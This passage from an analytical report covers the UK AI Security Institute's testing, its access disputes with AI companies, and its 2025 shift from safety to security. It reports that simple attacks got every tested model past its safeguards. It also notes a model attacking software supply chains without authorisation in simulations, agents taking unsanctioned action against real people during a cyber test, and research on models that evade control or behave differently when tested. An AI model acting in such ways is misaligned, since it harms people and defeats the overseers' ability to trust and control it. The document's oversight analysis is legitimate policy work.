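| Cyber | 83 puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 written privately by experts | The best models solved over half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as human experts |
| Acting as agents | Software tasks that take a person under an hour, and others that take over four hours | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks; none completed a long one |
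| Safeguards | Harmful requests to four of the models, with and without simple attacks | Under attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts with almost every request |

The safeguards results were the most troubling. Even without an attack, one model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful requests. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on similar but harmless questions, so a model that complied with a harmful request might answer it correctly. The results supported the complaint in Hogarth's essay that companies' protections were mostly cosmetic.

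The comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience and could spend an hour on each question with access to the web, but only two people answered each basic biology question and three answered each advanced chemistry question. AISI also used a language model to grade the answers. The model rarely passed an answer that a human marker thought wrong, but its grades matched those of human markers less often than theirs matched each other's on which answers were partly right. Answering questions is also very different from making a weapon. AISI recognised this and planned to test longer scientific tasks and run trials measuring how much a model helps a person.

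The exercise showed what an independent tester could find, but it hardly depended on privileged access. AISI attacked the safeguards through the models' standard interfaces, as any software developer could have. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know whether AISI had used the latest versions. Because the results identified the models only by colour, customers also could not tell which company's protections were weakest. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, which probably encouraged co-operation but spared the companies public comparison.

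AISI released Inspect, the software it used for the tests, at about the same time. Inspect gives a model questions or tasks and scores its responses, and anyone can use it for free. Ilott and Leung reported that by November 2024 other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it. Researchers elsewhere could now run the same tests without building their own software, though they still needed a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

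### Did the companies give early access?

Hogarth announced in February 2024 that AISI had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before release. That April, Politico reported that some of the leading companies had not given the institute early access. In the institute's May progress report, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model" before its release, that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, and that it would share more later. He did not directly address Politico's story.

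His reply is consistent with the press reports. He described one completed test, six months after ten companies had supported the agreement at Bletchley, and did not name the model or its maker. The word "engagement" could mean anything from full access to a series of meetings.

The situation had improved by November, when Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced ones. They did not say how many it had tested before release. All three companies mainly offered closed models, but early access would have been most valuable for open ones.

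The best public evidence of early access comes from two joint exercises with the American AI Safety Institute in late 2024. The UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and this time it named the models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described cyber and biological tests of o1. For the cyber tests, each institute used its own methods and reported its results separately. The British team tested o1's ability to find and exploit software flaws, operate across networks, and plan and carry out attacks. Using two sets of tests made it less likely that a flaw in one team's method would go unnoticed.

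### The case for legal powers

The main objection to this arrangement is that AISI depended on the companies it was supposed to check. A company could refuse access, delay it until just before launch or limit what the testers saw. If AISI found something alarming, it could tell the company and ministers but could not stop the release. AISI also had a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, since it would need their help with the next model. There is no direct evidence that it softened its findings, but people might worry that it did because it decided not to name the five models in 2024.

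AISI's leaders accepted part of this criticism. Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as a step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. But they insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that companies were ultimately responsible for their models. The AI Security Institute had argued a month earlier that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

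That is a good argument against making AISI's approval a condition of release, because a pass would imply more confidence than the tests could justify. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to give testers access to their models, because testers can learn something useful from a model without being able to prove it safe. A law could require this access without giving testers a veto.

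In his essay, Hogarth had called for strong state intervention, but as chair, in May 2024, he set out the government's view that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. The voluntary approach had the clear advantage of speed. AISI started testing unreleased models within about three months of its creation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI still had no legal power to compel access two years after Ilott and Leung described the plan for a statutory footing. If Hogarth had waited for a law, AISI would have missed several generations of models.

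### Access in late 2026

The arrangement broke down for a time in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

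The US administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, though they were not required to.

AISI kept publishing during the dispute. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models had. It also disclosed that year that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. An independent tester can evidently cause some of the harm it is looking for, so any law giving AISI more access would also need to cover how it runs its tests.

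Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered AISI highly effective and credited its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But they argued that it could no longer take early access for granted, and that it should also help build a British industry of independent testers and do more of its own research. Legislation could strengthen its position with the companies, but would help less against a conflicting request from Washington, because an American company would have to choose between a British legal duty and its own government's wishes.

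## How the mission was described, from safety to security

AISI's choice of tests depended on what its chair and ministers took the danger to be, and they described it differently over time. Three kinds of danger came up:

- **Loss of control:** a model acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it, which in the worst case could mean human extinction.
- **Harm to society:** ordinary and mostly lawful uses of AI do damage, through bias, misinformation or effects on the people who use it.
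- **Security:** somebody deliberately uses a model to make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit another crime.

Societal harms and security risks overlap. A chatbot that sways voters harms society even if nobody intended it to, and it is also a security problem if a hostile state set it up. But the two call for different experts. A virologist can judge whether a model would be useful to a terrorist, but probably not whether it treats job applicants fairly.

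### Hogarth's language in office

Hogarth's essay on God-like AI was mainly about loss of control, but as chair he talked first about security. The Taskforce's early concerns were cyber and biological threats, which officials could take seriously whatever they thought of superintelligence.

In September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The old name suited the original aim of spreading AI through the economy, and the new one suited a search for dangers of any kind in the most capable models. The new name also made some harms peripheral, because an unfair hiring tool, for example, can run on a model well behind the frontier.

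In October 2023, the aim was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. This again did not specify what the surprise might be, and was much more modest than slowing the AI race.

By May 2024 Hogarth sounded more like a minister. He ended that month's AISI progress report with a passage headed "Optimism and empiricism", which began with AI's "incredible capacity to improve our lives" and the value of the British AI industry (£3.7 billion a year and more than 50,000 jobs). He endorsed the government's caution about early regulation and noted that the UK had not yet introduced new legislation. AISI would supply the empiricism by measuring the risks, so that policymakers had evidence to act on.

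He presented all this as the strategy of the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, so it may reflect his official role more than his own opinions. He also insisted that optimism "does not mean blindly ignoring risks". Even so, the strategy is hard to reconcile with his essay, which had called for hardware controls before anyone could measure how dangerous the next models would be.

In the same report, his examples were now mainly about security. He expected the next big change to be AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, and AISI was "particularly interested" in whether they could help a malicious actor with cybercrime or with chemical or biological weapons. He did not raise the possibility of agents escaping human control.

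### Distant risks and present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit complained in 2023 that it favoured distant risks over existing harms. Gebru and Mitchell had made much the same objection to the open letter that spring, but now it applied to a government with a budget. The summit's programme partly supports the complaint, because only one of the four demonstrations by Hogarth's team was about harm to society.

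The government said it could work on both. Hogarth had recruited Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms, and in February 2024 he made societal impacts one of AISI's four test areas. In his May report he announced a programme to make society more resilient to AI. He also wrote that many of the risks would come from how people deployed a model in a particular setting rather than from the model itself. Several of his critics had argued something similar for years.

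Work on societal impacts was slower to appear. It was missing from AISI's first detailed results, published that May, and Chowdhury had already left. The subject may explain part of the delay, because a tester can attack a model's safeguards in an afternoon but has to study people over time to learn how a chatbot affects them. Still, anyone who doubted in 2023 that present harms would get equal attention still had good reason to a year later.

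### The announcement in Munich

After Labour won the general election in July 2024, Peter Kyle became technology secretary. On 14 February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The speech came three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

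Kyle's speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was mostly about growth and crime. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and argued that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, so security would help the economy. He described state-sponsored hackers using AI to write malicious code, and thieves who had impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stolen $25 million. He called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Critics of the Bletchley summit had described bias and exploitative labour in very similar language.

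He announced several changes to AISI's work:

- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. One of its subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, reports of which had quadrupled in a year.
- AISI would assess frontier models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning those with both peaceful and military uses, with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.
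- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The government would share these results with allies but not with the public.

The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added that AISI would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

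According to the release, AISI would also "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle argued that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counted as discrimination. This is a better reason to exclude free speech than to exclude bias, because researchers can measure whether a model gives worse answers to one group of people than to another and leave ministers to decide what to do about it.

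Ministers were inconsistent about how much was changing. Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but the release also described the announcement as a "reset" and the institute as "revitalised". Ten days later, in a written statement on 24 February 2025, he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". The new team and list of exclusions were real changes, but they did not require AISI to abandon its existing tests.

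### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, had arranged the deal. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to explore how Claude could help government agencies, and said the company would continue to work closely with AISI on evaluations.

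Hogarth had sold his Anthropic shares by then. He called the sale an "expensive" choice but the right one, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reported that the company's value had risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion.

The institutional conflict of interest was harder to remove. DSIT now wanted Anthropic's help with economic growth while also employing the people who looked for faults in Anthropic's models. There is no public evidence that the partnership affected any test, but announcing the two together did not help AISI's reputation for independence.

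### Had the focus always been on security?

In the press release, Hogarth said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team to evaluate "serious risks to the public". His February 2024 list of test areas is a good check on this claim because he wrote it a year before anyone needed to justify the new name.

| Test area, February 2024 | Remit, February 2025 | Change |
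|---|---|---|
| Misuse, for cyber, chemical or biological attacks | The same, plus fraud and child sexual abuse | Extended |
| Societal impacts | No equivalent; bias and free speech excluded | Left out |
| Autonomous systems | In Kyle's speech, how AI could "undermine human control"; missing from the press release | Kept, but less prominent |
| Safeguards | Kyle cited AISI's finding that attackers could get round every tested model's safeguards | Kept |

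Misuse and safeguards are clearly matters of security. Autonomous systems are a less clear case, because the threat is the model itself and may not involve a criminal or hostile state. Kyle did treat this as a security risk, saying that losing control of advanced AI, and particularly of AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". If security is that broad, Hogarth's claim covers three of his four areas. But the word then means nearly the same as "safety" did, and it is hard to see why the institute needed a new name.

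Societal impacts do not fit even the broad definition of security. For example, how people use chatbots and how that use affects them is a question of safety or welfare that does not involve an attacker.

Other evidence supports Hogarth's claim, including the Taskforce's early concerns and the number of security officials on his original advisory board. The claim fairly describes where AISI put most of its effort, but it omits one of AISI's original aims, which Hogarth had announced himself.

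### Critics and defenders

Journalists disagreed about whether the change broadened or narrowed AISI's remit. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), written before Kyle spoke, described a broader role, with AISI monitoring fraud and child abuse material as well as existential risks. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that AISI would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, though it noted that crime and security were already part of the remit. Computing was wrong to suggest that AISI was giving up on the wider risks, but the mistake was easy to make because the press release did not mention loss of control.

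The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, saw a "significant narrowing of focus". Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, accepted that national security was an essential duty and called quick action on criminal misuse "laudable", as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from AISI's scope, and he saw no clear plan for dealing elsewhere with the harms AISI would no longer study. He said there was still a need to understand how AI affected inequality, jobs and the environment.

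Birtwhistle pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which the UK had commissioned from Bengio, treated bias, discrimination and privacy as well-established harms of AI. Kyle had cited the same report in Munich for its warning that risks might come from the models themselves. Both described the report accurately. The evidence for bias was stronger, since people had already suffered from it, whereas Kyle admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from autonomous systems. The case for putting loss of control first therefore has to rest on how bad it would be.

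Kyle answered part of the criticism on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The government had therefore not abandoned the subject, but he did not say that either programme would examine frontier models before release. AISI was the body that had persuaded companies to allow this.

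The AI Now Institute objected to the new partnership with the defence laboratory in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It argued that the work signalled a shift towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities would be a danger. This goes further than the announcement. Kyle had asked the two bodies to assess what frontier models could do, and an assessment might just as well persuade the armed forces not to use them.

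### Research after the renaming

AISI continued to work on loss of control. Its first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* listed "oversight and control" of AI systems among the fund's subjects, alongside misuse and the protection of critical industries.

By late 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page gave seven examples of its research areas. Three of them concern models that might not do what people want:

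- **Alignment:** how reliably AI systems behave as intended
- **Control:** how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned
- **Autonomy:** whether systems can copy themselves, do their own AI research, manipulate people or otherwise evade control

Two more, cyber misuse and safeguards, are about security in the narrow sense. Despite the change of name, this is closer to the concerns of Hogarth's essay than his May 2024 progress report was. The Star reported that AISI was also studying whether models detect tests and behave differently during them. If they do, a reassuring result on any danger could be worthless.

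The remaining two areas, human influence and societal resilience, continue some of the work on society. A study AISI published in 2025 found that chatbots could shift people's political opinions. RealityTest, which AISI released in June 2026, tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. None of the seven areas is about bias, jobs or the environment. Birtwhistle was too pessimistic in fearing that AISI would ignore harm to society altogether, but he was right about several of the subjects he named.

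Secrecy is another lasting effect of treating AI as a security problem. According to The Star, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy makes sense for a method of getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot, which AISI staff demonstrated to a reporter in May 2026 using questions about anthrax. But it also means the public can't judge, from what AISI chooses to publish, how it divides its effort between the three kinds of danger.

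### Who led the institute afterwards

Hogarth did not leave when the institute changed its name. The UK government's register of his interests lists three consecutive terms as chair:

| Start | End |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | 11 December 2024 |
| 12 December 2024 | 9 February 2025 |
| 10 February 2025 | 9 December 2025 |

Hogarth's third term began four days before Kyle's speech, so ministers reappointed him just as they were preparing to change the institute's name. A minister, Ian Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, gave the time required as only ten days a year, so the director and senior staff must have done nearly all of the day-to-day management.

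Murray's answer, dated 18 December 2025, listed Hogarth's appointment among those that had ended. But Hogarth was still chair in May 2026, when The New York Times interviewed him for the article that The Star republished, and the institute's website still listed him as chair after Leung became vice-chair that September. Nobody seems to have succeeded him, and the government seems not to have published a notice of a fourth term, so it is unclear whether it reappointed him and, if so, when and for how long.

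The director changed twice in this period. Adam Beaumont arrived from GCHQ in autumn 2025, and his appointment seemed to some to extend the change of name to staffing. Transformer wrote that it appeared to cement the focus on national security, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step "away from safety". The research areas listed a year later don't support Hersey's description.

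Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete was a technology founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute in 2023. Nate Burnikell, who had been there from the beginning, became chief strategy officer. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office from DSIT, which the government had scrapped.
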